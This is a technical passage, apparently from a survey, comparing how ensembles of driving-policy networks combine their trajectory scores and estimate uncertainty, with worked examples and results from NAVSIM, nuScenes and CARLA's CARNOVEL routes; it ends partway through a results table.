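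The choice can depend on how serious each error would be. If all three members are equally likely to be right, A has a one-in-three chance of being a mistake. B is then better whenever that mistake would be more than three times as bad as the inconvenience of B. A crash is far worse than a slow or awkward turn, so the minimum is preferable when A might cause a crash. On an ordinary street where every candidate is safe, the geometric mean is likely to give more natural driving.

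### Averaging logs and averaging models

Filos and colleagues justify the mean of logs as Bayesian model averaging, and say that it uses the predictive posterior. The predictive posterior is the density of a trajectory after averaging over all plausible models. With an ensemble, it is approximately

p(y | x, data) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ qₖ(y | x)

This is an arithmetic mean of densities, whereas RIP-MA averages their logarithms. The logarithm is concave (its curve flattens as it rises), so by Jensen's inequality the average of several logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. For trajectory A, the mean of the log densities is −1.11 and the log of the mean density is −0.84. For B, both are −1.20 because all members give it the same score.

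When the members' scores differ only a little, the mean of their log-densities is roughly the log of the Bayesian average minus half the variance of the log-densities. Filos and colleagues use this variance to measure disagreement. Averaging the logs therefore penalises trajectories on which the members disagree, even though the formula contains no explicit penalty.

The gap is much wider for real trajectories than for A. A four-second trajectory has 80 coordinates. If two members' means differ by one standard deviation in every coordinate, their log-densities for the same trajectory can differ by 40, a factor of about 10¹⁷ in density. The log of the average density is within log K of the highest member's log-density, and log K is only 1.1 for three members and 1.6 for five. True Bayesian averaging would therefore rank trajectories almost the same way as the maximum, which is the most optimistic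 operator.

The workshop paper on the method contains some evidence for this. One of the operators Tigas and colleagues tested was log Σₖ qₖ, which ranks trajectories exactly as the predictive posterior does, but they called it "soft optimistic" and called the sum of logs "Bayes' optimal". In every group of scenes they tested, the share of plans that left the road differed by no more than one percentage point between the soft optimistic operator and the maximum. Their "soft pessimistic" operator, which corresponds to the harmonic mean in the table above, was similarly close to the minimum.

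The mean of logs is, in one sense, Bayesian. Bayesian decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, and if the utility of a trajectory is its log-density under the true model, the expected utility is the mean of the logs. Filos and colleagues suggest a related reading in which each member represents a separate task. The trajectory with the highest mean is then Pareto efficient, which means that no other trajectory scores higher with one member without scoring lower with another. Both arguments assume that the planner should maximise log-density. If utility were measured by the probability of a crash instead, there would be no reason to average logs.

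### The case for the minimum

Filos and colleagues choose the trajectory whose lowest score across the models is highest. They take this rule from robust control, which selects the action with the best worst-case result, because any model with a non-zero posterior probability could be the right one. Searching over all such models is generally intractable, but finding the lowest of the K scores from an ensemble is trivial.

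When the minimum selects B with a score of 0.3, B has a density of at least 0.3 whichever member is right. This guarantee holds only if at least one member is close to the truth in this scene, so it fails when all the members make the same mistake.

The minimum becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble gains members. If the members' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54. Adding members to improve the ensemble therefore also makes the planner more cautious.

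Later evidence for pessimism comes from outside driving. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) tested aggregation on Ant-v4, a standard simulated task with a four-legged robot. One version used the median of the ensemble's predictions during updates and the maximum when evaluating candidate plans. Using the minimum for updates and the median for evaluation instead improved performance substantially. According to the paper, the maximum led the planner to select trajectories with a high predicted return from one member and little support from the others. Since both operators changed at once, the result favours a pessimistic combination over an optimistic one but does not show whether the minimum is better than the mean.

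The mean and the minimum both did better than a single ensemble member on the unfamiliar simulated roads in the 2020 study, but neither was clearly better than the other.

### How one bad member can spoil the plan

The usual objection to the minimum is that a single badly fitted member can rule out every good trajectory. Suppose member 3 gives every trajectory in the scene a very low density, 0.01 for A and B and 0.02 for C. These are now the three minima, so the planner selects C, even though the other two members strongly prefer A. The geometric mean still selects A, because multiplying all of one member's densities by the same factor does not change the trajectories' ranking.

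Overconfident members cause a different error, which the mean does not prevent. Suppose two members predict that an expert would be at 0 m across the road, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the third predicts 1 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The minimum is highest at 0.76 m, the mean of logs at 0.93 m and the average density at 1.00 m. All three operators put the car closer to the third member's prediction, although the other two agree with each other, because a narrow Gaussian falls off so steeply that its log-density outweighs theirs. The minimum limits this effect better than the mean does. All three operators thus rely on each member's spread being realistic, which training does not ensure on unfamiliar roads.

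Aggregation can also produce a compromise that no member recommends. Suppose one member expects the car to pass 2 m to the left of a traffic island and another expects 2 m to the right, both with a standard deviation of 1 m. The two pessimistic operators, the minimum and the mean of logs, are highest in the middle, on the island, while the average density peaks near each member's expected path. If the members have learned to give almost no density to obstacles, the pessimistic operators also avoid the island, but the members may not lower the density at an unfamiliar obstacle.

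Averaging the trajectories themselves makes this problem worse, because the average of a left turn and a right turn goes straight ahead, even if something is in the way. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) takes a weighted average of three models' predicted trajectories and reports significantly smaller errors in rare situations. Most of the large improvements came when the models largely agreed on whether the vehicle would go left, right or straight but differed on its exact path.

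### Between the mean and the minimum

Filos and colleagues mention two softer alternatives to the minimum, but their results tables include neither. The first is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the worst fraction α of the scores. With five members and α = 0.4, the planner averages the two lowest. Setting α to 1/K gives the minimum, and setting it to 1 gives the mean. They suggest CVaR may be more useful when a model with non-zero posterior probability is pessimistic but trivial, for example because the approximation to the posterior is poor.

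In the three-member example, CVaR selects A when α is above 0.86 and B when it is lower. For α = 2/3, the planner averages the logs of A's two lowest scores, 0.1 and 0.6, which gives a geometric mean of 0.245, below B's 0.3. In an ensemble of three or five, even an average over the "worst 40 per cent" depends heavily on one or two networks.

The same CVaR formula can also express aversion to bad traffic outcomes, which is different from aversion to models that might be wrong. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) trains an ensemble of networks to predict a distribution of returns, the total reward a driving policy will collect. It uses CVaR to guard against the tail of bad returns that unpredictable road users may cause, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The controller accounts for disagreement between the networks separately, through a slack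 term.

The other alternative is to subtract a multiple of the spread from the mean:

score(y) = mean of log qₖ(y | x) − λ × spread of log qₖ(y | x)

The spread can be the variance or the standard deviation, and λ sets how cautious the planner is. With the standard deviation, the planner switches from A to B once λ exceeds 0.11. Unlike the minimum, this score does not steadily fall as the ensemble grows.

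Subtracting λ times the spread from the mean penalises high scores as well as low ones, a flaw that CVaR and the minimum do not share. Suppose a new trajectory D has densities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Every member gives D at least as high a score as it gives B, yet with λ = 1 the planner selects B, because D's one high score increases the spread by more than it raises the mean.

*GEM* (2026) uses the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of actions and rewards. The paper gives a reason for caution that applies to any planner with many candidates, which is that picking the highest score favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. If the scores of 100 equally good trajectories have independent random errors, the winner's score is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average, or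 about 3.2 with 1,000 trajectories. Subtracting the spread among the members' scores makes a trajectory with an overestimated score less likely to win, provided the members do not all make the same error.

### Finding the best trajectory

There are far too many possible trajectories of 40 positions for the planner to score them all, so Filos and colleagues search by gradient ascent with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate to its recent gradients. As with a single DIM, each step changes the trajectory to raise its score, which now combines the members' scores.

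Taking the minimum of the members' scores makes the search less smooth, because the gradient at each step comes only from the member with the lowest score. Raising that score may lower another member's until that one is the lowest, and the search then changes direction. It can zigzag along the ridge where two members' scores are equal, which is often where the best compromise lies.

Gradient ascent can also stop at a local peak. At a junction, a search that begins with a slight left turn may never reach a better trajectory to the right, so the planner may need several starting points. Filos and colleagues ran 50 searches from different random starts for each prediction in their test on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded traffic. They do not report how many starts they used for the simulated drives.

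Their faster alternative was the library of 64 trajectories, made by grouping similar expert trajectories with K-means clustering and averaging each group. The planner can score all 64 in parallel, while gradient steps must run one after another, which helps explain the 20-fold speedup. Tigas and colleagues had reported a 400-fold speedup with 128 trajectories. Since a larger library should take longer to score, the two papers probably compared their libraries with different gradient searches.

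The library failed on unfamiliar roads, probably because it lacked the trajectories those roads required, and an aggregation operator can only select from the trajectories it is given. Filos and colleagues left combining the library with gradient search to future work.

Later planners use much longer lists of trajectories. *DriveSuprim* (2025) gives 8,192 trajectories a rough score and examines the best 256 more closely. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) combines 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles to get 262,144 trajectories, then narrows them to 400 for detailed scoring. Both planners train a network to predict how well a trajectory would do under the rules of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, and use that prediction as the score instead of a log-density. NAVSIM's basic score runs from 0 to 100. It is zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, and otherwise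 depends mainly on progress, safety margins and comfort.

With lists this long, choosing a good trajectory becomes a bigger problem than having one on the list. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *DriveTTO* that picking the best of 16,384 listed trajectories for each of NAVSIM's standard test scenes would give an average score of 99.88, far above any planner in their comparison. Those scenes come from the same dataset as the training scenes, so the result does not show that the list would cover an entirely new road shape.

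A longer list of candidate trajectories does not always help on harder scenes. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, tested a scorer on Navhard, a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes with synthetic continuations. They combined 100 trajectories from a diffusion model with a fixed list. The planner scored 40.8 on the extended NAVSIM score with 16,384 fixed trajectories and 42.0 with 8,192. The researchers attribute the improvement to better generalisation with a less complex list. The result also fits the argument that with more candidates, the planner is more likely to choose one because of a scoring error.

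Search has also returned in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses a learned scorer as a reward function and looks for the trajectory with the highest predicted reward instead of ranking a fixed set. The method, TOAD, samples many variations of the car's controls, keeps the best and samples new ones around them, so it does not need gradients. But searching against one scorer has the same weakness as using a single DIM, because the search can find trajectories that the scorer overrates.

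### Several scorers in recent planners

Using several networks does not necessarily make a planner risk-averse. *NTR* (2026) trains two identical networks from different seeds, pools their candidates and selects a trajectory by predicted score, at roughly twice the computation of one network. If each candidate keeps the score from its own network, this is close to the maximum operator. Li and colleagues won the 2025 NAVSIM challenge with an ensemble of six scorers, which reached 49.4 on Navhard compared with 45.3 for the best single network. They do not specify how they combined the scores, so their result supports using ensembles but not any particular operator.

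Some planners use the same arithmetic as RIP for another purpose. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) selects a trajectory using a weighted sum of the logs of several scores. A score near zero can rule out a trajectory, much as one member's low density can when an ensemble's log densities are averaged. But all these scores come from one network and rate different aspects of the trajectory, so differences between them don't indicate model uncertainty.

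*DriveTTO* is the closest recent counterpart to RIP's worst case. Rao and colleagues take two scorers from separately trained planners, ChainFlow-VLA and DrivoR, and leave their weights unchanged. The method searches for improvements to a current trajectory b. For each candidate c it computes

gain(c) = min over m of [ Sₘ(c) − Sₘ(b) ]

where Sₘ is the score from network m. A candidate can replace the current trajectory only if both networks predict a gain, and the smaller gain determines the ranking. Subtracting the score of b removes any constant offset in a network's scores. A network that scores everything low therefore cannot distort the choice as member 3 did in the example above.

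Rao and colleagues tested the second scorer on six planners, adding 960 trajectories to each planner's 64 highest-ranked ones. The best available trajectory improved by 0.22 to 1.47 points, but the one DrivoR's scorer selected on its own was 1.49 to 1.89 points worse. When both methods had to select a replacement from the same candidates, ranking by the smaller of two gains was 1.45 to 2.35 points better than ranking by DrivoR's gain alone.

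The test was hard for DrivoR's scorer because 576 of the 960 added trajectories came from a search for candidates it rated highly, so many were likely to exploit its errors. This is realistic for a planner that searches against one scorer, but a second network may help less when the list of candidates is fixed. Even with both scorers, the longer list changed the result by only −0.17 to +0.36 points compared with the original 64 trajectories, so the second network mostly kept the extra candidates from making the result worse.

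The experiment gives stronger evidence for adding a second scorer than for using the smaller of the two predicted gains. In the full system, using the average gain instead changed the score by 0.004 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.04. Both versions required each scorer to predict a gain. This requirement had already removed the candidates on which the scorers disagreed about whether there was any improvement, where the minimum and the mean are most likely to differ.

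Agreement between the two scorers also did not prevent serious errors. The planner's original trajectories scored zero in 198 of 12,146 scenes. *DriveTTO* repaired about 102 of these on average, but it caused about 41 new zeros and lowered the score by more than 20 points in 118 scenes. Rao and colleagues chose some of their settings using the test scenes, so the gains still need confirmation on independent recordings. The full method takes a median of 1.31 seconds per plan. The simulator waited for each plan in their closed-loop tests, but real traffic would keep moving.

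## Uncertainty scores for one trajectory and for a whole request

A planner can always find the trajectory with the highest combined score, even when every candidate is bad. The vehicle therefore also needs a measure of how far to trust that trajectory, so it can decide whether to slow down or call for help. Filos and colleagues compute this measure for a single trajectory from the spread of the ensemble members' scores. Malinin and colleagues, who predict where other vehicles will go, compute a different measure for a whole prediction request, meaning one vehicle in one scene. Both papers call their measure uncertainty, but in the same scene one can be high while the other is zero.

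### Disagreement about one trajectory

Filos and colleagues measure disagreement about a trajectory y as the variance of its log-density over the plausible models. With an ensemble of K members, this is

u(y) = (1/K) Σₖ [ log qₖ(y | x) − m(y) ]²

where m(y) is the mean of the K log-densities. If three members give a trajectory −2, −3 and −4, the mean is −3, the squared deviations are 1, 0 and 1, and u(y) is 0.67. Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K, which gives 1.0 here, so engineers cannot carry a threshold on u(y) from one convention to the other. The calculation adds almost nothing to the planner's work, because the members have already scored the plan.

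Changing the unit of length shifts every member's log-density by the same amount, so it doesn't affect u(y). For the same reason, u(y) can be zero even when all the members assign a trajectory a very low density. This is intended, because a low density may only mean that the driver has many options.

However, u(y) still depends partly on aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose two members' means differ by 10 cm in one coordinate, and the trajectory follows one of the means exactly. If both members have a standard deviation of 5 cm, as they might for a parked car, their log-densities differ by 2 and u(y) is 1. If both have a standard deviation of 1 m, as they might at a busy junction, their log-densities differ by only 0.005 and u(y) is 160,000 times smaller. This is partly desirable, since a 10 cm difference matters more where experts' positions scatter by only 5 cm. But if all the members predict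 a wide spread on an unfamiliar road, u(y) may stay low even though their means are far apart.

### From sampled trajectories to a score for the request

In the task set by Malinin and colleagues, a system receives a scene and a vehicle and returns several possible trajectories. Each comes with a confidence, a weight that cannot be negative, and the weights for one request sum to one. The system also returns a single number U, its uncertainty about the request as a whole. The task allows a different number of trajectories for each request, because a car at a T-junction may need several and a car on a straight road only one. Their version of RIP always returns D trajectories, in six steps:

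1. Each of the K members samples Q trajectories, which gives G = KQ candidates.
2. Every member computes a log-density for every candidate.
3. An aggregation operator reduces each candidate's K log-densities to one score.
4. The ensemble keeps the D candidates with the highest scores.
5. A second aggregation operator reduces these D scores to one number, whose negative is U.
6. A softmax converts the D scores into confidences.

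The softmax gives trajectory d the confidence exp(s_d) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where s_d is its score and the sum runs over the D trajectories. The paper uses Q = 10 and D = 5. There is no gradient search or goal term, since the system does not know where other drivers are heading.

Malinin and colleagues try two operators, each time using the same one in steps 3 and 5. "Model Averaging" takes the mean. "Lower Quartile" takes the mean minus one standard deviation, although the lower quartile of a normal distribution is only about 0.67 standard deviations below the mean. The standard deviation measures how much the members differ about one trajectory in step 3, and how much the scores of the D trajectories differ in step 5. With Lower Quartile, a request with one very likely trajectory and four unlikely ones therefore gets a higher U than a request with the same mean score and five equally likely trajectories,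 even if the members agree completely in both cases.

### Three trajectories under two operators

Suppose three members score trajectories a, b and c, and the ensemble keeps two of them.

| Trajectory | Log-scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation | u(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −2, −3, −4 | −3.00 | 0.82 | −3.82 | 0.67 |
| b | −1, −1, −8 | −3.33 | 3.30 | −6.63 | 10.9 |
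| c | −5, −5, −5 | −5.00 | 0 | −5.00 | 0 |

With the mean, the ensemble keeps a and b. Their scores differ by 0.33, so the softmax gives them confidences of 0.58 and 0.42. The mean of the two scores is −3.17, and U is 3.17.

With the mean minus the standard deviation, b drops to last place because of the third member's −8, and the ensemble keeps a and c, with confidences of 0.77 and 0.23. Their scores, −3.82 and −5.00, have a mean of −4.41 and a standard deviation of 0.59, so U is 5.0. The rise from 3.17 to 5.0 comes entirely from the change of operator, so values of U are comparable only under the same operator.

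A true quartile would have given a different result. By the usual interpolation, the lower quartile of b's three scores is −4.5, which is above c's −5, so the ensemble would have kept a and b, as it does with the mean.

Trajectory c has the lowest disagreement of the three, although every member gives it a lower density than any member gives a. Judged by u(y) alone, c would seem the most trustworthy, so disagreement is only useful alongside the combined score. In RIP, the planner first selects the trajectory with the best score and then checks u(y), so it would normally select c only if every other trajectory scored worse.

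Trajectory b has the opposite problem, because nearly all of its disagreement comes from one member. If that member's score were −15 instead of −8, u(y) would rise from 10.9 to 43.6, although in practice both scores mean that the member assigns the trajectory almost no probability. Because u(y) squares the deviations, it is very sensitive to the exact values of tiny densities, which the demonstrations determine least.

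### What the confidences leave out

U must be computed from the scores before the softmax. The D confidences sum to one, so their mean is always 1/D, or 0.2 for five trajectories. The paper is inconsistent about this. Its numbered steps compute U before the softmax, but a footnote describes U as the negated aggregate of the confidences, using the symbol for the normalised weights. Under the footnote's version, U would be constant with the mean as operator, and misleading with the mean minus the standard deviation, because it would be highest when a single trajectory held all the confidence.

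The results of Malinin and colleagues are consistent with the numbered steps. In one test, they replace predictions with the recorded trajectories, starting with the predictions that have the highest U, and measure the area under the curve of remaining error. If U were the same for every request, the order would be arbitrary and the area would be about half the average error. For an ensemble of five BC networks with the mean as operator, half the average error on the full evaluation data is 32.6. The reported area is 10.6, so U must have varied between requests.

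Signs also need care, because U and the loss in a gradient search are both negated scores. In a code listing on their blog, Filos and colleagues negate each member's score and then take the minimum for the "worst case model". For trajectory b, the negated scores are 1, 1 and 8. Their minimum is 1, which corresponds to b's best score, −1, so the listing as printed optimises the best case. A worst-case planner would take the maximum instead. The post links to a separate full implementation, so the experiments may not have had the same error.

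The softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 100 from every score leaves the confidences at 0.58 and 0.42, although all the trajectories are now far less likely. Measuring the uncertainty of a whole request therefore requires U as well as the confidences.

The confidences are also unreliable estimates of how often a driver will choose each manoeuvre. They rank trajectories by density, which can depend more on how widely the positions scatter than on how common the manoeuvre is. A trajectory in this dataset has 25 positions, or 50 coordinates. Suppose left and right turns are equally common, but the positions of left-turning cars scatter 10 per cent more widely in every coordinate. The density around a typical left turn is then lower by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, because the same probability covers a larger space. If the ensemble keeps one typical trajectory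 of each kind, the softmax gives the left turn a confidence below 0.01.

### How U combines both kinds of uncertainty

With the mean as operator, U is simply the average of −log qₖ(y) over the members and the trajectories kept. If the ensemble kept all its samples instead of the best D, the expected value of U would be

U = (1/K) Σₖ H(qₖ) + (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(qᵢ ‖ qⱼ)

H(qₖ) is the entropy of member k, the average of −log qₖ over trajectories drawn from that member. It is high when the member spreads its density widely, so the average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. KL(qᵢ ‖ qⱼ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which log qᵢ exceeds log qⱼ over trajectories drawn from member i. It is zero only when the two members have the same distribution. Its average over all pairs measures disagreement between members, and Malinin and colleagues use it elsewhere in their paper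 as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The formula follows because each member contributes the same number of samples. Keeping only the highest scores lowers U but does not separate the two terms.

Two scenes, each with one coordinate and two ensemble members, illustrate the problem. In the first, both members have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, but their means are 1 m apart. The average entropy is 0.73 and the average divergence is 1, so U is 1.73. In the second, the members agree exactly and have a standard deviation of 1.36 m. The divergence is zero and the entropy is 1.73, so U is again 1.73. More training data might resolve the disagreement in the first scene but would not help in the second. Unlike U, u(y) distinguishes the two scenes, because it is 1 at either member's mean in the first and zero everywhere in the second.

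In real traffic, the entropy term could easily dominate. If the spread for a moving car is ten times that for a parked one in all 50 coordinates, U differs by 115 between them even when the members agree perfectly. U is therefore likely to be low for parked cars and high for cars crossing a junction, in both familiar and unfamiliar cities. This may help explain why U hardly distinguished shifted scenes from familiar ones. Malinin and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty may have been significant in all cases.

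U can also be computed for a single network, where disagreement between networks has no meaning. Malinin and colleagues report it for K = 1, where it can only reflect how unlikely the network's own best samples are. In the machine translation part of the same paper, they describe the analogous score as a measure of data uncertainty for a single model and of total uncertainty for an ensemble.

### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

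Suppose each member's log-density for a trajectory equals the true value plus an error common to all members and an error of its own. The common error shifts every score equally, so it cancels out of the variance and no threshold on u(y) can detect it. If the members' total errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their scores (dividing by K − 1) is on average a tenth of the variance of each member's error.

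Members trained on the same demonstrations can easily share errors. The random resamples that Filos and colleagues use make the members differ mainly about rare events. Each resample leaves out about 37 per cent of the drives, but if three drives pass a raised kerb, it has only a 5 per cent chance of leaving out all three. A misleading detail that accompanies every turn in the training town also appears in every resample, so all the members can learn the same spurious correlation.

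The score u(y) can also be low at the chosen plan even when the members disagree about the route. In the traffic-island example, two members expect the car to pass on opposite sides, and the minimum and the mean of logs both select the middle. Both members give that point a log-density of −2.92, so u(y) is zero. On either expected path, the log-densities are −0.92 and −8.92, and u(y) is 16. A planner that checked disagreement only for its chosen plan would therefore drive onto the island without a warning. Exact ties are less likely with more members, but maximising the minimum often leads to a point where the lowest scores are equal. Computing u(y) for the members' own samples as well would reveal the disagreement in this case.

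Larger networks may also disagree less without being more accurate on unfamiliar roads. If a large network's output were the average of m smaller, independent parts, its variance between training runs would be 1/m of the variance of one part. With 100 parts, the members' disagreement would fall by a factor of 100, but any error common to all the parts would remain. The parts of a real network are not independent, so how much disagreement falls with size has to be measured. Malinin and colleagues did not vary the size of their networks.

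If disagreement fell uniformly across all roads, it would do little harm, since engineers could lower the threshold to match. The warning would weaken only if disagreement fell more on unfamiliar roads than on familiar ones, or fell so far that ordinary variation hid the difference between them.

### Entropy as an alternative to variance

Another way to isolate epistemic uncertainty is to compare the ensemble's average prediction with the predictions of its members. The entropy of the average model, (1/K) Σₖ qₖ, measures total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the members leaves the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member, which measures epistemic uncertainty:

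I = H[(1/K) Σₖ qₖ] − (1/K) Σₖ H(qₖ)

Suppose a car can turn only left or right. If two ensemble members both assign a probability of 0.5 to each turn, the total entropy and the members' average entropy are both log 2, or about 0.69. The mutual information is the difference between them, which is zero, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one member instead assigns a probability of 1 to left and the other assigns 1 to right, the average prediction is still 0.5 for each turn, and the total entropy is still 0.69. But each member's own entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 0.69 and all the uncertainty is epistemic.

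Mutual information depends on everything the members predict, so it does not have the blind spot at the traffic island, where it is about 0.63, close to the maximum for two members. The maximum for K members is log K, however confident or different they are, so a single member with an extremely low score cannot inflate mutual information as it inflates u(y). The disadvantage is that mutual information stops rising once the members' predictions no longer overlap, so it is the same whether they are 5 m or 50 m apart.

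*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) used mutual information for driving networks before RIP. Its measures are computed from repeated random passes through a network that assigns probabilities to a set of classes, so entropy is easy to compute. *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses the same decomposition with a deep ensemble that classifies manoeuvres. For trajectories, it defines separate scores for comparing predictions from different ensemble members, different manoeuvres or both.

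For continuous trajectories, the entropies have to be approximated. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the final positions of each member's predicted trajectories. It then draws an equal number of samples from each member's mixture, pools them, and estimates the entropies from the average log-densities. This works even with networks that generate trajectories without giving their density. But it ignores how a vehicle reaches its final position, so it could miss a disagreement between two members whose trajectories pass an obstacle on different sides and end in the same place.

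The decomposition also inherits the ensemble's weaknesses. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) points out that the split depends on an approximation to the posterior distribution over models, and errors in that approximation can affect both terms. If three networks share a mistake, their mutual information and variance are both low. Both measures describe only differences among the trained networks, so a better formula cannot account for a hypothesis that none of them represents.

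### How well disagreement tracks error

Filos and colleagues found that the variance across RIP's members was a useful warning in the same crash test where a single model's likelihood was useless. This is the most direct evidence for u(y), because the policy was in control and the roads were new. The evidence is limited, though, because each method was judged on its own crashes and the researchers who ran the test had proposed the measure themselves.

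Distelzweig and colleagues provide a less favourable test on the nuScenes dataset of recorded traffic. They built ensembles of three from the published trajectory predictors PGP, LAformer and LaPred, and computed how strongly each measure correlated with the error of the best of five predicted trajectories. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean none.

| Ensemble of three | RIP's variance | Mutual information | Average entropy of members | Total entropy |
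|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| PGP | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| LAformer | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| LaPred | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| PGP with dropout | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| LAformer with dropout | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| LaPred with dropout | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

In every row, mutual information correlated more strongly with error than RIP's variance did, though neither correlation was strong. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in error, and one of 0.17 for about 3 per cent.

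Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that RIP's variance does worse because it is a heuristic. They also argue that variance suits predictions with a single peak better than predictions of trajectories, which may have several. This second argument applies fully to the variance of predicted positions, which is large at a T-junction even when all the members agree. It is weaker against u(y), the variance of log-densities, which is zero whenever the members assign the same density, however many peaks the distribution has.

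The sensitivity of u(y) to tiny densities seems a more likely cause. A few extreme values can greatly weaken the Pearson correlation they used. A vehicle with an alarm threshold needs only the ranking of scenes, so a rank correlation would be a fairer comparison and might narrow the gap. In the mixed ensemble, one type of network may also give systematically higher densities than another. That would produce a large variance in every scene, familiar or not, and could explain the correlation of 0.06.

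The table raises a broader doubt about whether measuring disagreement justifies using an ensemble. The entropy of a single network had a correlation with its error of 0.27 for PGP and 0.26 for LAformer. Both are slightly higher than the correlations for the mutual information of three such networks. Adding disagreement to the average entropy raised the correlation by at most 0.01 within the PGP and LAformer ensembles, and by 0.02 in the mixed ensemble. Only LaPred gained much, from 0.19 to 0.27, or from 0.15 to 0.21 with dropout.

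A natural explanation is that these were ordinary scenes, in which most errors come from drivers whose choices nobody could predict. Disagreement should matter more when the scene is unfamiliar. In weather forecasting, Malinin and colleagues found that disagreement between ensemble members was better than total uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar data, while total uncertainty was slightly better at identifying wrong forecasts. Their ensembles had ten models, each made of decision trees. They trained the models on data from tropical, dry and mild climates and took the shifted test data from snowy and polar ones. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a random shifted example above a random familiar one, where chance is 50 per cent. For precipitation, total entropy scored 66.8 per cent and mutual information, a measure of disagreement, scored 83.4 per cent. For temperature, total variance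 scored 66.0 per cent and the average divergence between members scored 79.9 per cent.

These results suggest using total uncertainty to judge whether a prediction is accurate, and disagreement to detect when the vehicle is in conditions unlike its training data. Weather tables are far simpler than traffic scenes, though, and the vehicle results in the same paper are for U, so they don't show whether u(y) would have detected the new cities.

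Distelzweig and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs by damaging nuScenes scenes. They reversed or shuffled the target vehicle's past positions, blanked out half of every vehicle's history, deleted three quarters of the lanes, and combined some of these changes. Mutual information correlated more strongly with error than RIP's variance did in 41 of 42 combinations of ensemble and damage. Its average advantage ranged from 61 per cent for PGP with dropout to 434 per cent for a LaPred ensemble, though these percentages are large partly because RIP's correlations were small. The correlation between total uncertainty and error mostly fell on the damaged scenes, so total uncertainty tended to be less informative on unfamiliar inputs, when a driver would need it more.

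In every comparison on damaged scenes, the mixed ensemble's total uncertainty correlated more closely with error than that of any single network. This was not consistently true of ensembles with a single architecture. An ensemble needs members that don't share errors, and different architectures may be less likely to share them. On the original scenes, however, the mixed ensemble was no more accurate than three copies of LAformer. Engineers who mix architectures in RIP would also have to correct for systematic differences in density before computing u(y).

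The mixed ensemble's mutual information was useful for detecting damaged scenes, but far from decisive. For most kinds of damage, the median damaged scene scored above the upper quartile of the original scenes, so an alarm set at that quartile would catch more than half of the damaged scenes but also go off for a quarter of the original ones. When Distelzweig and colleagues blanked out half the vehicles' histories, the median score was above the original median but not the upper quartile, so the same alarm would have missed at least half of those scenes. The damage imitates faulty sensors and maps, which may affect the ensemble's members differently from a roundabout that the sensors record perfectly.

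## Driving tests on unseen simulated roads

Recorded traffic can show whether an ensemble's disagreement rises with its forecasting errors, but not whether the ensemble can steer a car around a roundabout. In 2020, Filos and colleagues tested ensembles' driving in closed loop with CARNOVEL, their set of unfamiliar routes in the CARLA simulator.

### The CARNOVEL routes

CARLA's scripted autopilot drove the demonstrations in Town01, which has right-angled junctions. The test has 27 routes: seven with turns at unusual angles, four over hills, five through roundabouts and eleven in a busy town. The plan was to drive every route ten times with each policy, starting the simulator in a random state each time. A global planner supplied the destination and the simulator gave the car's exact position, so the test excludes errors in navigation and localisation.

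A run succeeds only if the car reaches its destination without an infraction, meaning an accident or a traffic violation. Filos and colleagues also counted infractions per kilometre and added two measures for unfamiliar roads. The detection score is the correlation between a policy's uncertainty and its infractions. The recovery score is the share of manoeuvres that succeed in unfamiliar scenes where policies that ignore uncertainty fail.

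Three baselines use behavioural cloning without a density over trajectories. Conditional imitation learning (CIL) takes a LIDAR scan and a command such as "turn left". Learning by Cheating (LbC) trains a teacher network on the simulator's record of the road and the other vehicles, then trains a second network to copy the teacher using only a camera. Filos and colleagues tested the camera network and the teacher as separate baselines, although the teacher relies on information no real car would have. The remaining policies are a single DIM and the best-case, mean and worst-case variants of RIP.

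The first table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | 66 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| LbC, camera | 0 | 50 | 8 | 20 |
| LbC, teacher | 3 | 5 | 0 | 65 |
| Single DIM | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| Best-case RIP | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 |
| Mean RIP | 84 | 97.5 | 38 | 65 |
| Worst-case RIP | 87 | 87.5 | 42 | 63 |

The second gives infractions per kilometre.

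| Policy | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIL | 7.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| LbC, camera | 5.8 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| LbC, teacher | 3.7 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
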